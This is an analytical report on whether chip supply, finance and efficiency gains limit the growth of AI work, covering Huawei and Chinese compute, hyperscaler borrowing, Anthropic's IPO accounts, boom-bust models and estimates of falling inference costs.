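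Huawei, China's leading designer of AI processors, should produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei's total computing power comes to under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that memory is the tightest limit in China too. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturer, SMIC, also wastes more silicon because it lacks EUV machines. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that only 26 per cent of the dies from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, against 90 per cent at TSMC.

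Besides using domestically made chips, Chinese companies import chips legally, smuggle them and rent processors in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. The 2027 total includes 2.8 million rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report, summarises the study. The totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.8 million by two methods in April, but gives that figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten. Even so, the Institute's estimates imply slightly less than a doubling in a year, while the world's stock recently tripled, which is consistent with slowing.

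Government decisions can also change this limit suddenly. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a processor two generations old. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. CFR and the Institute for Progress both want tight export controls, so they have reason to stress how much China would gain from looser ones. The Chinese government, by contrast, has told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, Heffernan reports.

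Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what domestic chips can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. It has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Two more buildings, expected to open in December 2026 and early 2028, would bring Horinger to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s. The computing power of the largest single site has lately doubled every seven months, so Horinger will fall further behind unless Huawei builds faster than it has announced.

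Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article on these findings, concludes that chips, not electricity, limit China's data centres. Horinger alone doesn't prove this. Its substation can supply 304 megawatts, well above present use, but part of the surplus will go to cooling and to buildings that have yet to open. Chip efficiency is better evidence. The newest Nvidia processors do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as the chips in Chinese sites, so a Chinese site needs about 2.5 times the power to match an American one. China has enough spare power to make up for some of the weakness of its chips in this way, but extra power can't make up for the missing memory.

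### What the gap between models suggests

Chinese AI models are months behind American ones, but they should be years behind if scarce chips strongly delayed capability. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China and that its best models lead by about 6.5 months. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. Others see a clearer American lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, and a joint US and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was well behind the newest American ones in cyber capabilities.

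At OpenAI's rate of fourfold growth a year, a sixteenfold lead in compute equals two years of growth. The Institute for Progress calculates that such a lead should put American models about 13 months ahead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) recounts that the institute attributes the shortfall, about half the expected lead, to distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's government rejects the accusation that its laboratories do this. The split between compute and distillation comes from a model of progress, not from a comparison of laboratories with and without access to American outputs.

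Thirteen months is the better guide for a worldwide chip shortage, and it may be too low. A country short of chips can learn from laboratories that have plenty, but if every laboratory ran short at once, there would be no stronger model to distil and less published research to borrow.

A lag in capability is also a poor guide to how much work people hand to AI. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone can run the models on hardware anywhere. By late 2026, Chinese models often led in the amount of text processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chip controls on China limit how much AI work runs there, but they do not stop a firm in Brazil from giving work to a Chinese model running on American processors.

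### Delay or slowing

There is no evidence so far of a cap. Each shortage on its own has looked like a delay. Packaging eased in about a year, and memory will probably ease between 2028 and 2030. Together, though, the shortages amount to slowing, because the next bottleneck has begun to form before companies clear the last one. The rise in rental prices in a year when supply more than doubled also suggests slowing, since it indicates that demand was growing faster still. The slowing is mild by most standards, since the industry doubles its output every nine months. It would be much sharper if processor output could grow only as fast as the supply of high-bandwidth memory, at 80 and then 40 per cent a year, without companies getting more out of each unit of memory.

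Chip rental prices are the quickest check on this judgement. If they fell for a year while AI use grew, supply would have caught up and the shortage would have been only a delay. If they kept rising after the new fabs opened in 2028, the case for slowing would be much stronger. If the gap between Chinese and American models kept widening after American companies had blocked distillation, that would show that scarcity delays capability more than the present gap of 6.5 months suggests.

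Chip supply would cap the handover of functions to AI only if something worse than a shortage happened, such as a war or blockade that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The world would lose about 90 per cent of its advanced logic chip production, and other companies would need years to replace it. Existing processors would keep running, so AI could largely continue the work firms had already handed to it, but further growth would have to wait for new factories outside Taiwan.

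## Finance: revenue, borrowing and the cost of capital

Companies pay for processors and data centres before either earns anything, so the growth of AI also depends on people willing to wait for their money. Two loops describe this dependence.

Delegating work to AI generates revenue that funds more compute. This makes AI work cheaper and encourages more delegation. Investors strengthen this reinforcing loop, because rising revenue leads them to expect further growth and invest more. The loop can also reverse. Disappointing revenue lowers expectations and reduces the money for compute, so products improve more slowly and revenue disappoints again.

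In the balancing loop, more building widens the gap between what the companies spend and the cash their business brings in (plus). They fill the gap by borrowing more and selling more shares (plus). Lenders and shareholders then ask for a higher return (plus), which leaves fewer projects worth building (minus), so building slows (plus).

How far the reinforcing loop can go depends on whether capital earns more or less as it accumulates. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, write the growth of capital, in slightly changed notation, as

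dK/dt = aK^ζ − δK − χ

Here K is the stock of AI capital, a is the reinvestment rate, δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year, and χ is the cost of deploying the systems. The exponent ζ describes how the yield grows with the stock. Capital can grow to infinity only if ζ is above 1 and the stock has passed a critical size. If ζ is below 1, capital levels off, and ignoring χ, the plateau is (a/δ)^(1/(1−ζ)). If ζ is 0.8, equipment that lasts three years instead of five lowers the plateau by 92 per cent. The equation leaves out the return that lenders require, but the working life of equipment matters just as much when that return is included.

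### The yearly cost of $100 billion of equipment

Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for equipment and pays it off in equal yearly instalments over the equipment's working life. With a cost of capital i and a life of n years, the yearly payment in billions of dollars is

100 × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

| Cost of capital | Working life | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 6 years | $21.6 billion |
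| 8 per cent | 5 years | $25.0 billion |
| 12 per cent | 5 years | $27.7 billion |
| 17.5 per cent | 5 years | $31.6 billion |
| 8 per cent | 3 years | $38.8 billion |

For equipment that lasts five years, raising the cost of capital from 8 to 12 per cent adds 11 per cent to the yearly payment, while cutting the working life to three years at 8 per cent adds 55 per cent. Even at 17.5 per cent, the yield on the riskiest AI bonds in early December 2026, five-year equipment costs less per year than three-year equipment at 8 per cent.

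Revenue matters as much as the cost of capital. If the equipment earns $30 billion a year after running costs, its owner can afford a cost of capital of about 15 per cent. If earnings fall by a fifth, to $24 billion, the owner loses money even at 8 per cent.

Nobody yet knows how long AI processors will keep earning revenue. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's statement that servers and network equipment, about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure, generally have useful lives of six years. If the equipment earned revenue for only three years, it would cost 80 per cent more per year. The rise in processor rents in early 2026 suggests that customers still want older chips. A glut would shorten the chips' useful lives, because customers don't rent old chips when new ones are cheap.

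A rise in interest rates increases the yearly payments on long-lived assets proportionally more than those on short-lived ones. For an asset financed over a twenty-year life, a rise from 8 to 12 per cent increases the yearly payment by 31 per cent. Expensive credit might therefore slow the building of power stations and transmission lines more than the purchase of chips.

### How the largest companies pay

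In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure that year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of this, Alphabet for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect considerably more in 2027. Bank of America puts that year's total for the large cloud companies at up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

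Until recently the four could pay for everything out of their own profits. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report, their spending on property and equipment in the first nine months of the year rose by 93 per cent from a year earlier to $496.7 billion, while the cash from their operations rose by 24 per cent to $498 billion. In the same months of 2025 they had $144 billion left over after this spending. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in those months of 2025.

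In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) of minus $45.2 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's Russian-language article *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports these figures from the Financial Times. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

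Borrowing has grown accordingly. Analysts at the bank Wells Fargo estimate that the bond market has financed about a third of AI capital spending in 2026, a higher share than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s or the shale oil boom, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*. Estimates of total debt depend on what is counted. The data company LSEG counts more than $500 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2026, while Wells Fargo counts $623 billion for the whole technology sector.

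Some of the people who sell these bonds think the market is close to its limit. Maureen O'Connor, who heads Wells Fargo's sales of investment-grade debt, told Bloomberg TV that investors start to resist when a single issue exceeds about $25 billion. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Binge Hits a Wall* adds that advisers now recommend that each company sell bonds no more than twice a year. Together, these limits would allow Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to borrow $250 billion a year, and LSEG already counts $279 billion for the large cloud companies in 2026. O'Connor expects more borrowing that stays off the companies' balance sheets. Banks also earn fees from arranging those deals, but her $25 billion figure is specific enough to check against the next few large issues.

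The limit could matter in 2027. Bank of America's estimate comes with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, which implies about $1,000 billion of cash from operations. In the first nine months of 2026 the four largest companies generated operating cash at a yearly rate of about $660 billion. Another 24 per cent of growth would bring that to about $820 billion and leave a shortfall of about $340 billion. Bank of America may also count Oracle, but Oracle's cash flow is too small to change this much. The $340 billion shortfall is close to a Goldman Sachs forecast, also relayed by LaC News24, of $400 billion of new debt in 2027. Either the companies' profits must grow much faster than they did this year, or outside investors must supply far more money than the bond market seems ready to absorb through large issues.

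### Shares, leases and suppliers' money

The companies are already turning to other sources of finance. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in its largest sale of shares so far, and SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Meta will pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Private investors who finance such buildings carry much of the risk, and Meta's capital expenditure may understate what it has promised to pay.

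Suppliers finance their customers too. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's share sale, Finance.ua reports. Broadcom has also promised to back Anthropic's leases of Broadcom chips. A Reuters analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* found that Broadcom's bonds have the highest median spread of five large chipmakers. A supplier that funds its customers can keep sales growing after other lenders have become wary. If demand for AI then fails, the supplier loses both new orders and the money it used to fund earlier ones.

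The companies reply that the spending will pay for itself. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors "We can fund this plan", and said he believed that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. It grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter, so this forecast requires only slightly faster growth, though from a larger base each year. Meta expects the cost of running its Muse AI to fall more than tenfold within a year, and thinks this will make Muse profitable once revenue has grown. Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, after which growth should need no outside money, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Executives who need investors' money have every reason to be optimistic, and investors have not simply believed them. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after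 publishing their third-quarter results.

### Anthropic's accounts

Most of the money invested must eventually be recovered from customers who pay for AI work, and Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of whether it will be. The company published a prospectus in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November, the first of the leading language-model developers to do so. OpenAI has not listed its shares and files no such accounts. Press reports of its revenue and cash burn, some based on unnamed sources, deserve less weight than Anthropic's accounts.

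*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of the year. About $72 billion of this involved no spending. Anthropic had raised money through notes that holders could convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed them.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi that examines the prospectus closely, reports that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used only about $9.4 billion since it was founded. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent on the previous quarter. Spending on infrastructure and computing was nearly $9 billion in the first half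 and about $5 billion in the third quarter.

Anthropic's payment commitments are far larger. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, found that it owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. This includes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or between two-thirds and nearly all of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. The payments probably start low and rise, which gives Anthropic time to increase its revenue. But thezvi counts about $800 billion in commitments, which would require a great deal of growth. Anthropic can easily meet its commitments if revenue triples, but if revenue stalls, it will struggle to pay the companies that built data centres in reliance on them.

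Credit raters put Anthropic's bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade. Shareholders have been more willing to fund the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Several of these companies sell it chips or computing, so part of the money will return to them as revenue. Customers' payments to Anthropic are no less real for this, but money from suppliers is weaker evidence of confidence than money from investors who sell Anthropic nothing.

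### Which borrowers pay more

When lenders doubt a borrower, they ask for a larger spread, which is the extra yearly return over US government bonds. Spreads are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A Reuters analysis carried by CNA tracked 110 bonds over the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
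| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave, bonds without collateral | 557 |

An extra 15 basis points is negligible for the four giants, adding about $0.1 billion to a yearly payment of $25 billion in the $100 billion example. But Oracle owes far more than it generates in cash, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, relies on revenue still to come. Borrowing costs also depend on a data centre's tenant. Spreads rose by 61 basis points on the bonds of a data centre that Amazon leases, and by 290 on the bonds of Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave leases. Galaxy sold the Helios bonds in July at a yield of 9.875 per cent, and by 5 November they yielded 13 per cent, according to CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*.

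The change is smaller across the whole market. Mint reports that spreads on highly rated US corporate bonds rose from about 74 to 95 basis points in a year. Spreads on junk bonds, the debt of companies with low ratings, reached 348 in early November, the highest since May 2025. Mint also reports that spreads on AI-related junk bonds are nearly 350, about 100 above the rest, but these two figures cannot both be right if the index for all junk bonds stood at 348.

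Borrowers can get a lower interest rate by pledging collateral. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 17.5 per cent, and the company plans to avoid issuing more at such rates through 2027. It expects to pay 7 to 7.5 per cent on its next loan because it is pledging Nvidia chips as collateral, and the loan would cover more than 90 per cent of the related spending. New equipment would then cost CoreWeave about as much as in the 8 per cent row of the first table. This works as long as lenders trust the resale value of the chips, which would fall fastest in the same conditions that would leave CoreWeave unable to pay.

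Spending totals so far show little sign of the last link in the balancing loop, in which more expensive finance leads companies to abandon building projects. The four largest companies' combined spending plans for 2026 hardly changed between July and October. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late and expects to spend more in the coming months. Delays elsewhere have also made finance more expensive. S&P downgraded the bonds of the data-centre company Edged Compute after delays to power lines pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. Investors quoted by CNA in November expected political uncertainty to affect spending from 2028 onwards but to have little effect in 2027, because many of that year's projects are already under way.

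### Does AI investment raise interest rates for everyone?

AI companies may also make borrowing more expensive across the whole economy. They compete with other firms for workers, materials and savings. If the economy cannot quickly supply more of these, prices rise, and the central bank raises interest rates to stop inflation. Heavy sales of AI bonds can also push rates up, because investors demand higher returns to buy them. Data centre builders then face higher rates too, which limits the boom.

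In September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75 to 4 per cent, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*. It kept the rate there in October, although two members wanted another rise. Its next meeting is on 8 and 9 December, according to Mundo Now's *Fed Holds Interest Rates Steady at 3.75%-4%; Two Officials Back Hike* (2026), so the range held through November. Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* lists AI investment among the forces keeping growth strong.

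But AI does not seem to be the main cause of inflation. Consumer prices rose by 3.7 per cent in the year to September, and Mint attributes the latest rise largely to energy prices, which the Iran war has pushed up. Excluding food and energy, prices rose by 2.6 per cent. Consumer spending is also strong.

The effect on bonds is mixed too. *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026), a note by the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, reports that the large cloud companies account for 8 per cent of the dollar bonds issued so far in 2026. It warns that so much new debt could lower the price of other companies' bonds. In September, however, at the top of the market, buyers were cautious about AI issuers and bid eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

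Even if AI spending caused the whole September rise, the rise would hardly slow chip purchases, because a quarter of a percentage point adds less than 1 per cent to the yearly payment on five-year equipment. It would affect a household with a thirty-year mortgage or a company building a bridge more. As with electricity and memory, other people would run short before the AI industry did. A slowdown in AI spending could also lower interest rates. Abiel Reinhart, an economist at J.P. Morgan, thinks that a slower data-centre build-out could materially slow business investment as a whole, and a weaker economy would give the Federal Reserve a reason to cut rates, which would make the next wave of building cheaper.

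### A model of boom and bust

Markets can swing without any help from a central bank. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, ask when too much investment brings on a bust of its own accord. An AI winter is a period in which money and interest desert the field, as they did after a boom in the 1980s. For a single product, their model follows supply x, demand y and investment z:

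dx/dt = bz − dx
dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply, x, which decays at the rate d. Unmet demand, y, grows towards the size of the market, u, and falls as supply satisfies it. Sales are αxy, where α measures how effectively supply meets demand, and they attract new investment, which fades at the rate c. With the values that Roman and Bertolotti chose and a market size of 100, supply dies out if α is below 0.001. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and above that it swings up and down indefinitely without any outside shock. Unmet demand in the settled state is 0.1/α, so the swings begin when α is high enough to leave only about a fifth of the market unsatisfied.

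An extended version of the model connects ten such products, each to about five others. A product's market grows when demand for its neighbours is high compared with its own, and the market never shrinks. Irregular booms and busts appear in this network at values of α that would leave a single product steady. Two runs that start almost identically soon differ widely. Each boom tends to be larger than the last, until demand collapses.

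Investors in the model respond only to current sales. It has no lenders, interest rates, debts or expectations, although its conclusions concern hype and speculation. Roman and Bertolotti use the same parameter, α, for the speed at which supply meets demand and the speed at which sales attract investment, so a higher α could mean either better marketing or overexcited investors. They did not estimate the parameters from data. Their evidence is a resemblance between their curves and trade in non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that attracted a speculative craze, but the resemblance is visual and many models produce jagged curves.

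In these equations, demand above zero always starts growing again once supply has shrunk far enough. It can stay very low for a long time but cannot vanish, so the final collapse can be read as a long delay. Roman and Bertolotti claim only that a new AI winter is possible under present conditions, and they do not predict when. The part of their argument that carries over to AI finance is the modest, plausible claim that a boom can end without bad news from outside when investment reacts strongly to sales.

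### A limit that depends on belief

Power stations and memory factories take years to build, but the supply of finance can change within weeks because it depends on what investors believe about future revenue. In October, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to Reuters, which did not name them. Less than a month later, investors bought Anthropic's shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, and the price rose by about 18 per cent on the first day. Data-centre bonds were falling in the same weeks, which shows that finance can tighten for one part of the industry while it loosens for another.

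Data centre construction responds slowly to changes in opinion. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations, together more than five times its capital expenditure for 2026. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts. If lenders withdrew tomorrow, much of the building would continue for a while. This delay makes it more likely that companies will build more data centres than customers will pay for.

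At the end of 2026, finance is the binding limit for some of the weaker builders, whose borrowing costs have jumped, but not for the four largest companies. Those four can still borrow almost as cheaply as before, and late deliveries have limited their spending before lenders' reluctance could. This could change in 2027 if their cash flow grows no faster than it did in 2026.

A loss of confidence would most probably only delay delegation. Data centres and processors would outlast the companies that went bankrupt buying them, and lenders have returned to the technology industry after earlier crashes. If lenders charged 12 per cent interest instead of 8 for many years afterwards, equipment would cost about a tenth more per year, which would slow delegation mildly.

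Finance could cap the handover of work to AI only if AI work kept earning less than it cost. Lenders would then be responding to customers' unwillingness to hand over more work at a price that covers the equipment. In that case cheaper credit would not restart growth for long, but reducing the cost of AI work might.

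## Whether greater efficiency loosens the limits

AI work becomes cheaper when developers find a way to get the same result from less compute. That also eases a shortage of power or chips, because a data centre that needs half as much compute per task can do twice as many tasks. The supply ceiling is therefore a product of two quantities:

K = Q × e

Q is physical compute, the number of operations the world's AI processors can perform in a year, and e is the amount of delegated work each operation yields. K is the product of the two, so its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of theirs. If Q grows 2.6-fold in a year and e grows threefold, K grows 7.8-fold.

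Suppose a country stops connecting new data centres to its grid. Owners of existing centres can still replace old processors with new ones that do about 1.3 times as much computing per watt each year, and developers can still improve their algorithms. If better algorithms triple e every year, the ceiling K grows 3.9-fold a year without any new power. If the country cannot buy new processors either, K still triples. In the growth model, a ceiling rising 3.9-fold a year only delays delegation that would triple each year if nothing were scarce. The result depends on whether e really triples, and on how much more AI work people want once it gets cheaper.

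### How fast algorithms and chips improve

AI companies rarely disclose how much computing a task takes, so researchers infer it from prices. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) took the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete standard tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. They estimated that, among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

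Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published weights, which sell at close to cost because any provider can run them. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. The result, about threefold a year, is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

The paper's estimate is less certain than a single number suggests. When it included models that were not the best value, prices fell only a little over half as fast. For software repairs, it had 21 prices and too few open models to estimate a separate trend. It also cites, as roughly agreeing with its result, experiments that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with the hardware held constant. If that is the gain over the whole period, as the wording suggests, efficiency rose only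 about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the ceiling for the country without new power would rise 2.3-fold a year, less than a tripling, and the power limit would slow delegation instead of only delaying it.

Other estimates vary far more. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In September 2026 it gave a single figure of thirteenfold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in the listed price per token.

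| Estimate | What falls in price | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Inference at a fixed level of performance | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | AI at a given level of performance | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given test score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, with algorithms alone | About 3-fold |
| Zhu | A token from a model of given capability | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |

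Only the threefold figure measures the effect of algorithms alone. The highest figures tend to describe abilities that the best models have only just acquired. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A function that AI has just become able to perform may therefore become cheap very quickly, while AI work that was already cheap gets cheaper slowly.

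Performance per watt improves much more slowly than algorithms do, and estimates of its growth agree more closely. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while their power use doubled each year, which implies that performance per watt rose 1.25-fold a year. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, which implies a yearly gain of about 1.33-fold.

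Counting operations can also understate what new processors achieve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Newer processors therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work per operation. But some of this gain probably comes from extra memory, the scarcest component, which the industry had to buy. Multiplying the 1.8 by the threefold algorithmic gain would also be wrong, because the algorithmic figure is based on prices and may already include part of the same improvement.

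### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. If the price falls by 40 per cent while the number of tokens rises by two-thirds, the cost does not change. Token prices have been falling, but the number of tokens per task has been rising because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

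Changes in the price per token are hard to measure because models also change in quality. Statistical agencies often follow the price of the same product from month to month. If an AI model costs $2 per million tokens all year and a much better model appears in June at the same price, an index that follows each model separately shows no change, although buyers can now get more for their money. Zhu therefore built an index that tracks the price of a given level of capability from month to month. He matched 21,024 listed prices to a capability scale fitted to 4,605 test scores.

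Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by 7 per cent a year, while the price at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year. The true rate for constant capability could plausibly lie between 10 and 59 per cent. The average price of the models on sale rose, so the whole fall in the price at constant capability came from better models entering the market at similar prices. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when providers introduced several cheap and capable models. The price at constant capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

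Algorithms may have kept improving during that pause. Processor rents rose in the same period, and a provider that cannot meet demand has little reason to pass on savings. List prices also leave out discounts, which Zhu could not observe.

Models may have seen test questions during training, which raises their scores without making them more useful. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine tests he could examine. Removing those six from his capability scale hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 40 to 29 per cent a year, because his index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. If leaked questions have inflated scores, the cost of a given score falls faster than the cost of a given ability, and the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues could have the same fault.

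After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish that the price of completed tasks fell at all. His data here are weak. He took the number of tokens per task from one set of measurements in July or August 2026 and applied it to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the thirteenfold estimate, which measured the cost of completing tasks, so his result does not refute that estimate.

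Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose between three- and eighteenfold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. A firm that delegates the same work each year therefore pays less and less for it, while a firm that always delegates the hardest work AI can do may pay more. On the science questions, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per test.

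Harder work costs more partly because it takes more steps, as Epoch AI notes, and partly because of how firms set up their agents. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, found that sharing a task among several agents cost 1.7 to 4.0 times as much as using a single agent, depending on the kind of model. The choice of model affected the cost much more. At list prices in October 2026, a single run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and about 5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model with published weights.

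The rising bills need not make delegation unaffordable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that they reflect longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It estimates that a leading model costs roughly 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks at its METR time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and that this share has not risen as models improved. A firm must also find and repair the failures, which could cost more than the model does. Still, the model's bill could rise several times over before compute became the main expense.

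### The rebound effect

Cheaper AI work attracts more use, which offsets part or all of the saving in compute. The size of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose each task needs a tenth of the compute and so costs a tenth as much. If the elasticity is 1.3, firms delegate about twenty times as many tasks (10^1.3), and total compute use doubles. If it is 0.7, they delegate about five times as many, and compute use halves.

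An elasticity above 1 produces Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that industries burned more coal as they used it more efficiently. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, think it highly plausible that AI will follow the same course. They also give the best evidence for caution about that prediction. During the internet boom around 2000, forecasters predicted a surge in data centres' energy use that did not happen, largely because data centres became much more efficient.

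The example assumes that the extra compute exists. If the stock of processors is fixed, firms can delegate at most ten times as many tasks as before. At an elasticity of 1.3, the price of a task would then fall to about 17 per cent of its old level instead of 10 per cent, and an hour on a processor would cost about 70 per cent more. Greater efficiency would therefore let firms delegate more tasks while making processors scarcer. High processor rents are a poor sign that scarcity is holding delegation back, because they can accompany a very large increase in AI work.

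Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that it is well above 1. When inference gets cheaper, they say, firms buy more answers and also redesign their agents to reason longer, read more background material and use more tools, so each task takes more compute. The mechanism is plausible and fits the costs of shared agents. But Zhang and Zhang derive their result from assumptions about firms' behaviour, and their simulation cannot test those assumptions because it also relies on them.

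Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This suggests that an elasticity of demand above 1 is the safer assumption for now. The report doesn't prove this, because models improved over the same period, and better models attract customers even at unchanged prices. The elasticity should also decline as firms run out of functions they are willing to delegate.

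### Efficiency against demand in two energy models

In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) distinguish two rebound effects. The direct effect is that cheaper AI leads to more use of AI. The indirect effect is that if AI makes the economy more productive, people earn more and spend the extra income on goods and travel that need energy. Sterman and Turliuk conclude that without climate policies, the two effects could erode or reverse the savings from efficiency.

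Sterman tested these ideas in En-ROADS, a climate simulator that MIT helped to develop. According to Walsh, in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, improving AI's energy efficiency faster had a negligible effect on warming by 2100, partly because AI and data centres produce only about 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy. A 25 per cent boost to the world economy raised expected warming from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees. The size of the boost is an assumption, and the simulations concern climate, so they do not show whether electricity supply will limit AI. But they suggest that a successful AI industry would face more competition for electricity from the rest of the economy.

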